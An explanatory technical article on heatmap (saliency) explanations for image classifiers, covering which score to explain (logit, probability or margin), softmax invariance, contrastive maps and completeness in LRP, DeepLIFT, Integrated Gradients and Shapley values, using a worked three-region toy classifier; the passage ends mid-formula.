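# Heatmap explanations and the classifier's score: when a heatmap faithfully tracks the decision

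## What a heatmap, a score and a decision are

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "dog" or "pneumonia". A heatmap explanation of one such answer gives each part of the picture a number for its share in the classifier's output and displays the numbers as colours over the picture. Engineers use heatmaps, also known as saliency maps, to look for faults in a model. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) write in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that medical software displays them beside a prediction on the assumption that whoever reads the image will notice when the model relies on the wrong part of it. Jaheen (2026) writes in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* that people in breast screening take a map that highlights a lesion as evidence that the malignancy score is based on the cancer. Whether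 the map is good evidence of this depends on what its numbers stand for.

### From pixels to a decision

A computer stores a picture as an array of numbers, one per pixel in a grey image and three in a colour one. A neural network transforms this array layer by layer, and its last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each class.

Chapagai and colleagues trained two networks of common design on chest X-rays, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16. DenseNet-121 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image. It turns a 320 × 320 pixel image into a 10 × 10 grid with 1,024 numbers at each position, then averages each of the 1,024 over the grid. For each of 14 findings, such as fluid around the lung, it computes a logit by taking a weighted sum of the averages and adding a constant, the bias. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer. It cuts the image into a 20 × 20 grid of patches,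 mixes information between them through attention, and gathers the result in one extra unit. It computes each of the 14 logits as a weighted sum of the numbers in that unit.

A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function converts the logits of all classes into probabilities. With S(c) for the logit of class c, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, give it as

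P(c) = exp(S(c)) / Σ exp(S(k)),

where the sum runs over all classes k. The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. The decision is the class with the highest score. Softmax keeps the order of the classes, so logits and probabilities always lead to the same decision.

The margin m is the logit of one class minus the logit of a rival, and its sign shows which of the two has the higher logit. When there are only two classes, m also determines the first class's probability, P. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the exponential of the first class's logit gives P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)).

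Some classifiers can assign several classes to the same image. A patient can have an enlarged heart and fluid around the lung at once, so the X-ray networks compute a separate probability for each finding and flag the finding if that probability exceeds a threshold. Here, Chapagai and colleagues define the margin as the finding's logit minus the logit of the threshold, which replaces the rival class's logit.

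A classifier small enough to check by hand makes these quantities concrete. It divides a picture into three regions, A, B and C, each either present (1) or absent (0), and it has two classes:

dog logit = 0.5 + 3A + B

cat logit = 0.2 + 3A + 0.5C

A could be a furry body, which counts equally towards both animals, B could be a dog's muzzle, and C could be a pair of pointed ears.

| Regions | Dog logit | Cat logit | Margin (dog minus cat) | Dog probability |
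|---|---|---|---|---|
| All present | 4.5 | 3.7 | 0.8 | 0.690 |
| All absent | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.574 |

The decision is "dog" in both rows. The empty picture is classified as a dog because the constant 0.5 is larger than the constant 0.2.

### Sensitivity and contribution

An attribution is the signed number that a method gives to one input feature (a pixel, patch or region) for one output of the model. A heatmap shows these attributions arranged in the shape of the picture. Red usually marks features that raise the output, and blue marks features that lower it (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*). Attribution is only one way to explain a prediction. Others use similar examples, rules, or a changed input that would have led to a different answer (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature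 Attribution*).

A pixel's importance can mean either the score's sensitivity to the pixel or the pixel's contribution to the score. If the score depends on a single pixel x, with f = wx + b, the sensitivity is w, because a small change in x changes the score by w times as much. The contribution is wx, the part of the score that would disappear if x were 0. With w = 2, x = 3 and b = 1, the score is 7, the sensitivity is 2 and the contribution is 6. The remaining 1 is the bias, which doesn't depend on the pixel. If x drops to 0, the contribution also drops to 0, but the sensitivity stays at 2.

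Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with two investments. Someone puts 100,000 dollars in a fund that multiplies it by 1.05 over ten years and 1,000 dollars in another that multiplies it by 10, and ends up with 115,000 dollars. The second fund ranks far higher by sensitivity, so the next dollar should go there, but the first ranks higher by contribution, because it accounts for 105,000 dollars of the final sum and the second for only 10,000.

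A contribution also needs a baseline, the reference input that stands for absent features. The phrase "if x were 0" already assumes a baseline of 0. With a baseline value x′, the contribution becomes w(x − x′). On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a black pixel contributes nothing against a black baseline and −w against a white one, even though the picture and the model are the same. Sarpong and Commey list the common choices: an input of zeros, the average of the data, samples from the training set, or a blurred copy of the picture. For the three-region classifier, the natural baseline is the picture with all regions absent. A then contributes 3 to the dog logit of the full picture, B contributes 1, and C contributes nothing.

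Real networks are not linear, so their sensitivity to each pixel varies from picture to picture. Simonyan and colleagues approximated the network near a given picture with a linear function. Its weights are the gradient, the rates at which the score changes with each pixel, and their map shows the size of each rate. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes that weather forecasters have long computed the same quantity to find how a forecast changes with its starting conditions.

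Such a map does not account for the score. According to Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, sensitivity for a car detector shows what makes the image "more/less a car", not what makes it a car. In the version they discuss, each pixel gets the square of its gradient, so the values add up to the squared length of the gradient, which can be large when the score is small and small when the score is large. Completeness is the property that attributions sum to the explained score or to its difference from the score at the baseline, and it makes sense to ask for it only with contributions.

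### The main families of method

*Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) sorts attribution methods into seven families by their formulas. The most common methods for images work as follows.

- Plain gradient methods compute how fast the score changes with each pixel at the picture itself, which is a sensitivity.
- Gradient × Input multiplies this rate by the pixel's value, while Integrated Gradients averages the rate along a straight path from the baseline to the picture and multiplies the average by the pixel's distance from its baseline value.
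- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network in shares, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels, and DeepLIFT does the same with the score's difference from the baseline.
- Occlusion covers or blurs one part of the picture at a time and records how far the score drops.
- Shapley methods, of which SHAP is the best known, average a feature's contribution over all orders in which one could add the features to the baseline.
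- LIME switches patches of the picture on and off many times, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's answers, and reads the attributions from that model's weights.
- Grad-CAM weights the activation maps of a convolutional layer by their averaged gradients, adds them up, and keeps only the positive part.
- Attention maps display the weights with which a transformer combines its patches.

These methods can give very different maps for the same picture and the same score. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest, compared with a map coloured evenly across the X-ray. For their transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed moderately on this measure, with rank correlations between 0.51 and 0.62 (1 would be perfect agreement). Grad-CAM's correlation with either never exceeded 0.23. Sarpong and Commey trace many such disagreements to unstated choices in the methods,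 including the baseline, the path from it and how features are masked. If that is right, two maps can differ without either being wrong, because they measure different things.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

A heatmap is faithful if it agrees with what the model's score depends on, and plausible if it agrees with what a person expects to see highlighted. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew this distinction for language models and warned against confusing the two. Their example is a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the program reached it. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

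For the three-region classifier, a heatmap for the dog logit that coloured the ears brightly would look sensible, because dogs have ears, but it would be wrong, because C does not occur in the formula for that logit.

In medical images, the plausible place for a heatmap to highlight is usually the lesion. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, warn that a map may cover the lesion even when altering the highlighted region hardly changes the prediction. In a brain-tumour experiment, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, added a training objective that rewards a network for producing consistent heatmaps when the picture is flipped or cropped. The map's highest point then fell inside the tumour in 36.0% of pictures, up from 27.2%. Of three faithfulness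 tests that alter the picture and measure the change in probability, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. These results show that better placement is not evidence of greater faithfulness. They don't show that faithfulness stayed the same, because the differences are small and come from a single random seed.

A heatmap can also miss the lesion and still accurately reflect what the classifier relied on. In Jaheen's study, the peak of the Grad-CAM map hit 44% of cancers in dense breasts and 58% in other breasts. Much of that gap came from differences in the kinds of lesion in each group. But when Jaheen filled in the lesion with surrounding tissue, the malignancy score also fell less in dense breasts. This means the classifiers relied less on the lesion in those breasts, and a faithful map should reflect that.

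The best-known case of an implausible but faithful heatmap comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). The paper examined an older type of classifier, based on Fisher vectors, that recognised horses in a public photo collection very well. Its LRP heatmaps concentrated on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a source tag. Cutting out the tag sharply weakened the "horse" score, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". A deep network for the same task had heatmaps on the horse and rider, and removing the tag barely changed its decision. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022), however, describes a deep network, VGG16, that uses watermarks of Chinese characters to recognise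 cartons.

The cutting and pasting proved the point about the horses, and later work shows that the heatmap alone would have proved little. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs using pictures with a watermark mostly on the dogs, with the same watermark on half of each class, or with no watermark. All five attribution methods they tried highlighted a watermark in a test picture, regardless of how the network had been trained. The presence of the watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance of that area, while its link with the class during training explained at most 3%.

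This does not quite show that the maps were unfaithful. The networks trained without watermarks ranked dogs and cats somewhat less accurately once most of the dogs carried one, which suggests that the mark moved their scores. The maps did not show whether a network had learned the watermark as a shortcut. The strength of the highlighting also does not track the degree of reliance very well. In the horse-and-zebra experiments of *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025), once more than a quarter of the images carried a planted watermark, the mark's average rank among 12 image segments rose only from about 2.3 to 1.5. Over the same range, the watermark's effect on accuracy grew from 3.6% to 50%, at which point the classifier had learned only the mark.

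A heatmap can be plausible and faithful even when the decision is wrong. Between 47% and 66% of the findings that the X-ray networks flagged were false alarms, depending on the network and the hospital. For the convolutional network, the Grad-CAM maps of false alarms concentrated on the chest about as much as those of correct flags. Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false alarm also rests on strong evidence in the chest.

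### What the user has to settle

The maker or user of a heatmap has to know which score it explains before interpreting it. Between the empty and the full picture, the three-region classifier's dog logit rises by 4.0, its margin by 0.5 and its dog probability by 0.116, and one set of attributions cannot add up to all three amounts. Even if the heatmap explains the dog logit, the attributions might sum to the whole logit of 4.5 or to the 4.0 by which it exceeds the baseline. Finally, the maker or user has to choose a test, which is a change to the picture or the model that could show the map is wrong.

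## Choosing the score to explain: logit, probability or margin

For the three-region classifier's dog logit, the heatmap of the full picture gives 3 to A, 1 to B and 0 to C. These values add up to 4, which is how much the logit rises from the empty picture to the full one, so the map explains the dog logit exactly. But someone who reads it as an explanation of the decision will think that the furry body, A, is the main reason the classifier chose "dog".

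The body has no influence on that choice, because it adds 3 to the cat logit as well. Subtracting the cat logit from the dog logit gives

margin = 0.3 + B − 0.5C,

and a heatmap of the margin gives 0 to A, 1 to B and −0.5 to C, a total of 0.5. Removing regions from the picture confirms that this second map describes the decision.

| Regions removed | Dog logit | Cat logit | Margin | Dog probability | Decision |
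|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 3.7 | 0.8 | 0.690 | dog |
| A | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.690 | dog |
| B | 3.5 | 3.7 | −0.2 | 0.450 | cat |
| C | 4.5 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 0.786 | dog |
| A and C | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.786 | dog |

Removing A leaves the dog probability at 0.690. Removing B lowers it to 0.450 and changes the answer to "cat", although B's share of the dog-logit map is only a third of A's. Removing both A and C lowers the dog logit by 3 but raises the dog probability.

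*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines faithfulness for a score that the user names, which may be the logit or the probability of the predicted class. The class stays fixed when the input changes, so the score in the row without B is still the dog score, even though the classifier's answer is now "cat".

### What softmax cancels

The trouble with region A is an instance of a general property of softmax. Suppose that someone adds the same amount g(x) to every logit, where g can be any function of the picture x. The probability of class c is then

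exp(S(c) + g) / Σ exp(S(k) + g) = exp(g) exp(S(c)) / (exp(g) Σ exp(S(k))) = P(c),

because exp(g) appears in every term and cancels. The gradient of the logit does change, from ∇S(c) to ∇S(c) + ∇g. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that g is arbitrary, so the gradient of a single logit can take any form at all while every probability stays the same. They conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

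Adding 10C to both logits of the three-region classifier changes the dog-logit map to A 3, B 1, C 10, so the pointed ears now look like the strongest evidence for "dog". The classifier still gives each picture the same answer, with the same probability, as before. The margin map doesn't change either, because the added term cancels when one logit is subtracted from the other.

Training does not determine g, because the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class, is unaffected by anything that softmax cancels. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) infer that two training runs could produce networks with the same probabilities and very different logit gradients. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023), also by Lerma and Lucas, demonstrates the problem on VGG19,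 a convolutional network for everyday photographs. The altered network gave the same outputs as the original, but its Grad-CAM heatmaps for the logits were strongly distorted, while those for the probabilities were unchanged. The horse classifier's odd heatmap exposed a real fault, its reliance on a source tag, but this distortion appears without any change in the model's answers.

*Beyond Softmax* (2025) describes the same weakness in class activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM. Adding the same constant to every class's weight for one activation map changes the heatmap but leaves the probabilities the same. A positive constant brightens the heatmap wherever that activation map is strong. A large enough negative constant turns positive weights negative, and the region vanishes from any heatmap that shows only positive values.

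None of this shows that ordinary networks have misleading logit maps. In practice, logit gradients often pick out the object, and Srinivas and Fleuret asked why, given that nothing in the classification task forces them to. Their answer starts from a different reading of the logits. Let the joint density of a picture x and a class c be

p(x, c) = exp(S(c)) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the total equal 1. Bayes' rule then returns the softmax formula for the probability of c given x. A logit is thus an unnormalised log-density, and its gradient shows how to make the picture more typical of the class. A furry body is typical of dogs, so it deserves a high value on such a map, whether or not it helps to tell dogs from cats.

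Srinivas and Fleuret suspected that logit gradients look orderly because this implicit density resembles that of real pictures. They tested this on an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They added a training objective, score-matching, that made the implicit density match the data more closely. The gradients became more structured and worked better as explanations, while weakening the match had the opposite effect. But the added objective also lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%. A tidy logit map may therefore depend heavily on what the network has learned about how its training pictures look.

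The density reading also affects how to test a heatmap. Many tests delete pixels and record the change in the score. If the score is a logit, that change equals the logarithm of the ratio of the altered picture's density to the original's, so the test measures how typical the altered picture is of its class. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend recording the change in probability or accuracy instead. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) adopts this practice for a language model, replacing the raw logit of an earlier protocol with the softmax probability because a change in one logit may be mostly a shift common to the whole vocabulary.

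### The case for logits

Probabilities have a weakness of their own, which is that their gradients fade when the classifier is very sure. With two classes, the gradient of the probability P is

∇P = P(1 − P) ∇m,

where m is the margin. The factor P(1 − P) is 0.25 when P is 0.5, 0.214 at the 0.690 of the full dog picture, and only 0.0099 at 0.99. It shrinks in the same way as P approaches 0.

In an extreme example from Cai (2025), *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, ResNet-18 assigned "axolotl" a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵ for a picture of one. Grad-CAM highlighted the animal when it explained the logit but not when it explained the probability. Two methods from 2026 use logits for this reason: *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which attributes a language model's predictions to its components, and *GAUGE* (2026), which weighs evidence from several kinds of input. *GAUGE* also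 shows that taking the logarithm of the probability does not solve the problem, because the gradient of −log P with respect to the predicted class's logit is P − 1, which still goes to 0 as P approaches 1.

In the two-class formula, fading dims the whole map without changing its pattern, because the factor P(1 − P) is the same for every pixel. Rescaling the colours therefore recovers the margin map, unless the values have become too small for the computer to represent accurately. Methods that accumulate gradients along a path from the baseline also fade less, because the classifier is rarely certain along the entire path. For the three-region classifier, Integrated Gradients on the dog probability gives A 0, B 0.231 and C −0.116, which is the margin map on a smaller scale.

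A better argument for logits is that a probability mixes the evidence for all classes. Region C does not affect the dog logit, yet removing it raises the dog probability from 0.690 to 0.786 because it lowers the cat logit. A developer who wants to know which parts of a picture the network treats as dog-like may not want the heatmap to highlight the cat's ears. The probability also depends on which classes the classifier includes. If it gained a third class, "fox", with a logit of 4.5 for the full picture, the dog probability would drop to 0.408 even though the dog logit would be unchanged.

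Logits are also easier to divide into contributions than probabilities. The last layer usually computes a logit as a weighted sum, so each term is a contribution, but this additivity is lost after softmax. *IG-Lens* (2026) reduces this advantage by including softmax in the path along which it integrates, which lets it divide a language model's probability exactly among the layers.

For some classifiers, these scores do not conflict. The chest X-ray networks of Chapagai and colleagues score each finding separately against a fixed threshold, so adding any amount to a finding's logit changes its probability. A heatmap of the logit's change from its baseline value therefore also shows the margin's change. Similarly, Wang and Wang point out in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022) that in two-class problems a single output already contains the comparison that a softmax classifier spreads over two logits.

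### What experiments have found

Theory favours the probability or the margin as a description of the decision, but measured results depend on the method and the test. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) compared the two scores on networks in which they had planted a known piece of evidence. They retrained each network on a set of pictures, some of which carried a false label and a pattern called the trigger, so that the trigger made the network answer with the false label. For a picture with the trigger, a good heatmap of that label should highlight the pattern.

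The benchmark replaces the highest-ranked pixels with those of the clean picture and records how often the false answer survives. It also records how much of the trigger those pixels cover. Yang and colleagues tested nine methods on three image collections and found different preferences in each family:

- Methods based on class activation maps, such as Grad-CAM, tended to remove the false answer more reliably when they explained probabilities.
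- Integrated Gradients and related methods did better with logits.
- Plain gradient methods fluctuated between the two.

Logits led to better coverage of the trigger for both the gradient and the integration methods. The differences shrank as the number of classes grew.

These results are the opposite of what Lerma and Lucas advise. They recommend logits for Grad-CAM, because its gradients can vanish when it explains probabilities, and probabilities for path methods, which avoid that problem. They argued from the formulas and a few example maps, whereas Yang and colleagues measured the outcome. But a newer measurement supports Lerma and Lucas on path methods. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) presents a variant of Integrated Gradients that normally explains probabilities. Switching to logits worsened its score on DiffID, a test that inserts and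 deletes pixels, in all nine combinations of three datasets and three classifiers, by an average of 0.1287. The ranking of the methods stayed the same.

The difference between the tests may explain part of the disagreement. A trigger pushes the network towards one label, as region B does for "dog", and a good map of either score should highlight it. Ordinary photographs contain more evidence shared by several classes, like region A, so the choice of score affects the map more. No experiment here isolates this cause, so users can't treat "logits for one family, probabilities for another" as an established rule.

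A comparison can also favour one map because of the measure it uses. Wang and Wang nudged the pixels of ImageNet photographs, which cover 1,000 classes, in the directions given by different gradient maps. The map of a single logit was good at raising that logit, while maps that took rival classes into account were better at raising the probability and the accuracy. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) found the same pattern in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. Yang and colleagues guarded against this by measuring changes in both logits and probabilities, and the methods' preferences held under either measure.

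### Explaining one class against another

People who ask why a classifier chose a class often have an alternative in mind. A contrastive heatmap explains why the classifier chose one class rather than another, and the margin map is its simplest form. *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020) built such maps from gradients without changing the picture. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) also set out to answer "Why P rather than Q?" in *Counterfactual-based Saliency Map*.

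With more than two classes, one must choose how much weight to give each rival. Wang and Wang compare three ways of subtracting the rivals' logit maps from the map of the chosen class. Mean contrast subtracts the average over all other classes. With 200 bird species, almost all of them irrelevant, this hardly changes the original map. Max contrast subtracts only the map of the strongest rival, which gives the margin map. The margin maps for the two leading classes are exact negatives of each other, and a third plausible class has no effect on them.

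Weighted contrast, their own proposal, subtracts every rival's map in proportion to how strongly the classifier favours that rival. The map E(t) of the chosen class t becomes

E(t) − Σ α(s) E(s), with α(s) = exp(S(s)) / Σ exp(S(k)),

where both sums leave out t. The weights α(s) are the softmax probabilities of the rivals when t is not an option. Wang and Wang prove that for gradients this is the same, up to scale, as explaining the probability of t directly. The result extends to Grad-CAM if the method keeps its negative values. Cai derives the equivalent formula

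E_prob(c) = P(c) Σ P(k) [E(c) − E(k)],

with the sum over all classes k other than c. It explains why probability maps remove shared evidence: each rival's logit map is subtracted from that of the chosen class. In a picture with a tiger cat and a boxer dog, Grad-CAM for the "tiger cat" logit also highlighted the boxer, while the map for the probability did not.

Cai also suggests explaining the sum of the logit and the logarithm of the probability. The logit keeps the map visible when the classifier is almost certain, and the log-probability still subtracts the contribution of rival classes. However, adding g(x) to every logit also changes this sum, so the combined score can be manipulated in the same way as a logit.

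The effect of contrast is largest for the runner-up class. Wang and Wang selected bird pictures whose second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. On average, this runner-up had 0.290 of the top two species' combined probability. The researchers then blurred everything except the areas that a Grad-CAM map marked as evidence for the runner-up. Its share rose to 0.406 with the logit map and to 0.776 with the weighted contrast map. Keeping only the areas marked as evidence against the runner-up should have lowered its share. The share fell to 0.137 with the weighted contrast map but rose to 0.418 with the logit map.

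In one picture of a black-footed albatross, the network gave the albatross a probability of 0.221 and the similar northern fulmar 0.731. Blurring the regions that the ordinary map marked as negative for the albatross cut the albatross's probability to less than 0.05, because the remaining parts of the bird supported the fulmar even more. Blurring the regions that the contrastive map marked as negative raised it to 0.835.

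Eriksson and colleagues repeated the blurring experiment on the bird pictures and got very similar results, but they could not reproduce the look of the published heatmaps. Their ordinary Grad-CAM maps had much larger negative areas than positive ones, contrary to the original description. They suspect an undocumented difference in how the maps were drawn. They also adapted the method to vision transformers.

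*DiffCAM* (2025) compares a picture with a chosen group of other pictures instead of a rival class. The group can even belong to the same class as the picture, so the method could show how the network represents one dog differently from other dogs. There is no margin between classes to explain in that case, because all the dogs share a class.

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sorts these questions along two axes. The reference frame is pointwise ("Why husky?") or contrastive ("Why husky and not shih-tzu?"). The granularity is a single class ("Why husky?") or a group of classes ("Why dog?"). A heatmap that highlights fur texture could be a good answer to why the dog is a husky rather than a shih-tzu but a poor one to why it is a dog rather than a cat, so a viewer needs to know the question to judge the heatmap.

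For each of four questions that earlier tests neglected, they specify a score to explain and a metric. To compute each metric, they blacken between 10% and 90% of the picture, starting with the highest-ranked pixels, and summarise the resulting changes in probability by the area under a curve. The table includes their results for two methods on ImageNet with ResNet-50. Higher values are better.

| Question | Score explained | What the metric rewards | Iterated Integrated Attributions | Integrated Gradients |
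|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why sports car and not convertible? | Sports car minus convertible | The convertible's lead over the sports car | 25.07 | 13.48 |
| Why sports car and not other cars? | Sports car minus the sum of other cars | A fall for the sports car and a mean rise for other cars | 5.38 | 2.68 |
| Why car? | Sum of all cars | A mean fall across all cars | 46.17 | 27.64 |
| Why car and not truck? | Sum of cars minus sum of trucks | A mean fall for cars and a mean rise for trucks | 36.42 | 23.53 |

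Iterated Integrated Attributions, which integrates gradients over several layers of the network, came first on all four metrics for every network and dataset. Three of the four authors had helped to develop it, so an independent comparison would be useful. It came third on CDROP, an older contrastive metric, which Elisha and colleagues regard as a fault of that metric. They also conclude from the higher values in the group rows that groups are easier to explain than single classes. This conclusion is less certain than the ranking of methods, because the metrics average over different numbers of classes and so have different maximum values.

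Some of the scores in the table need care if they are built from logits. Adding g(x) to every logit leaves the difference between two classes unchanged, but it changes a sum over ten car classes by 10g(x), and the difference between that sum and a sum over six truck classes by 4g(x). Using averages instead of sums would fix this for the contrastive scores. For "Why car?", the natural choice is the sum of the car classes' probabilities, which is the probability the classifier assigns to the picture showing any kind of car.

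### Which score for which question

Wang and Wang found that logit maps are better at locating the object and probability maps at showing what separates it from other classes, and they recommend choosing case by case. For the three-region classifier, the choice looks like this:

| Question | Score to explain | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What raises the dog score, whatever it does for "cat"? | Dog logit | 3 | 1 | 0 |
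| Why "dog" and not "cat"? | Margin | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Why is the dog probability this high? | Dog probability | 0 | 0.231 | −0.116 |

The margin over the runner-up is normally the best starting point for explaining a decision, because its sign determines which of the two classes wins and its gradient doesn't fade as the classifier becomes more confident. If several rivals are close, the probability or the weighted contrast takes all of them into account. A logit map can show what a network associates with a class, but it shouldn't be presented as the reason that class won.

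The software's default may determine which score the heatmap explains. Classifiers written in PyTorch, a common programming library, usually output logits, and softmax is applied in a separate step. As Wang and Wang point out, popular explanation tools therefore often apply Integrated Gradients to a logit, even though its inventors proposed it for probabilities. To get a probability map, the user has to add softmax to the model before running the tool. For a margin map, the user has to add an output that subtracts one logit from the other.

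## What the heatmap's total should equal

The three-region classifier's dog-logit map adds up to 4, while the full picture's logit is 4.5. The 0.5 difference is the constant in the formula. Whether the map falls short depends on what its total should be.

Let R(i) be the attribution of feature i. One version of completeness requires the attributions to account for the whole score f(x) of the picture x:

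Σ R(i) = f(x).

The other version requires them to account only for the difference between this score and the score of a baseline x′:

Σ R(i) = f(x) − f(x′).

With the empty picture as the baseline, the dog-logit map satisfies the difference version but not the whole-score version. The two can be reconciled by reporting f(x′) beside the map as a separate number that belongs to no feature, since the map's total plus f(x′) equals f(x). *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) describes this as standard practice for Shapley values and calls the separate number an intercept. The two versions also agree whenever the baseline's score is 0, so it matters what a score of 0 means.

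### Zero as the point of indecision

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* and asked that the heatmap's values sum to the whole score, f(x). They had in mind a classifier that answers "yes" when f(x) is positive and "no" when it is negative, so it is most uncertain at f(x) = 0. Positive attributions are then evidence for the class and negative ones evidence against it, and their total shows how far the evidence has moved the score from zero. If the output is a probability, they subtract 0.5 first.

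A softmax logit of 0 doesn't mean the classifier is undecided. A dog logit of 0 wins against a cat logit of −1 but loses against a cat logit of 1. The margin between the two logits is 0 exactly when the classes tie, so the argument from indecision supports dividing up the whole margin of 0.8 rather than the dog logit.

One way to do this is to find a root point, an input x₀ at which f is 0, and approximate the score from there with gradients:

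f(x) ≈ Σ (x(i) − x₀(i)) · ∂f/∂x(i), with the gradient taken at x₀.

The margin of the three-region classifier is 0.3 + B − 0.5C. Suppose regions can fade gradually, so B and C can take any value between 0 and 1. One root point removes the muzzle and fades the ears to 60% strength, which gives B an attribution of 1 and C −0.2. Another keeps the ears intact and fades the muzzle to 20%, which gives B 0.8 and C 0. Both maps add up to 0.8, but only the first shows the ears counting against "dog", because only the first root point changes the ears.

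Bach and colleagues wanted a root point close to the picture, where the approximation is most accurate. In a deep network, the closest one may look identical to the original, which makes the comparison uninformative. Searching along a straight line towards a picture of another class can lead to an input that resembles no natural image. LRP needs no second picture, so it avoids this search.

### How each method reaches its total

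LRP treats the score as a quantity, relevance, that starts at the output neuron and moves down through the network. Neuron i sends neuron j the amount z(ij), its activation multiplied by the weight of the connection. Neuron j adds up these amounts and its own bias to get z(j). If neuron j has relevance R(j), the basic rule passes a proportional share to neuron i:

R(i←j) = (z(ij) / z(j)) · R(j).

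If a neuron has no bias and its two inputs contribute 3 and −2, its output is 1. If its relevance is also 1, the inputs' shares of that relevance are (3/1) · 1 = 3 and (−2/1) · 1 = −2, which add up to 1. A single share can therefore be larger than the total. If the neuron counted against the class and had a relevance of −1, the shares would be −3 and 2. The second share would be positive because an input that lowers such a neuron's output is evidence for the class.

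A neuron that feeds several others adds up the shares it receives from them and divides the sum among its own inputs in the same way. Each step preserves the total, so the pixels' shares sum to f(x).

This is exact only when there are no biases. With a bias of 1, the neuron's output would be 2. If its relevance were also 2, the inputs would still receive 3 and −2, and the remaining 1 would stay with the bias. Bach and colleagues allow the user to spread this remainder over the inputs. For the dog logit, splitting the constant 0.5 equally would add 0.167 to every region and bring the total to 4.5. But it would give relevance to the ears, which don't appear in the formula for that logit. Reporting the constant separately avoids this.

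DeepLIFT works with differences from the start. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, have the user choose a reference input, their word for a baseline, and record the activation of every neuron for it. The contributions C(i) of the inputs to an output t must then satisfy

Σ C(i) = Δt,

where Δt is the output's difference from its reference value. They call this property summation-to-delta. Constants drop out, because they are the same for both inputs.

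The method was meant to handle saturation, where a score has stopped responding to its inputs. Consider a network that needs only one of two inputs:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b).

When y = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b) and both inputs are 1, y is 1, its gradient is 0, and removing either input leaves y unchanged, so Gradient × Input and occlusion give both inputs 0. DeepLIFT compares this state with a = b = 0, where y is 0. Between that baseline and the current state, 1 − a − b falls by 2 and max(0, 1 − a − b) falls by 1, so DeepLIFT's Rescale rule counts each unit of change as half. Each input receives 0.5, and the two scores add up to the total rise in y.

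Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, note that LRP is equivalent to DeepLIFT with every neuron's reference activation set to 0. LRP's total, which is the whole score, is therefore also a difference, measured from a state in which every neuron is inactive. In a network with biases, there may be no picture that produces this state.

Integrated Gradients moves from the baseline to the picture in a straight line. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the attribution of feature i as

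IG(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x(i) dα,

with the gradient taken at the point x′ + α(x − x′). As α goes from 0 to 1, this point travels from the baseline to the picture. By the chain rule, the score changes along the way at the rate

df/dα = Σ (x(i) − x′(i)) · ∂f/∂x(i).

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives f(x) − f(x′). Integrating the right side gives the sum of the attributions, which therefore equals f(x) − f(x′). The proof requires the score to be continuous, with a well-behaved gradient almost everywhere, as it is for networks built from the usual components. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, observe that the same theorem covers curved paths, so the path affects how much each feature receives but not the total.

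Shapley values replace the continuous path with steps. Let v(S) be the score when only the features in the set S are present, and let N be the set of all n features. The Shapley value of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

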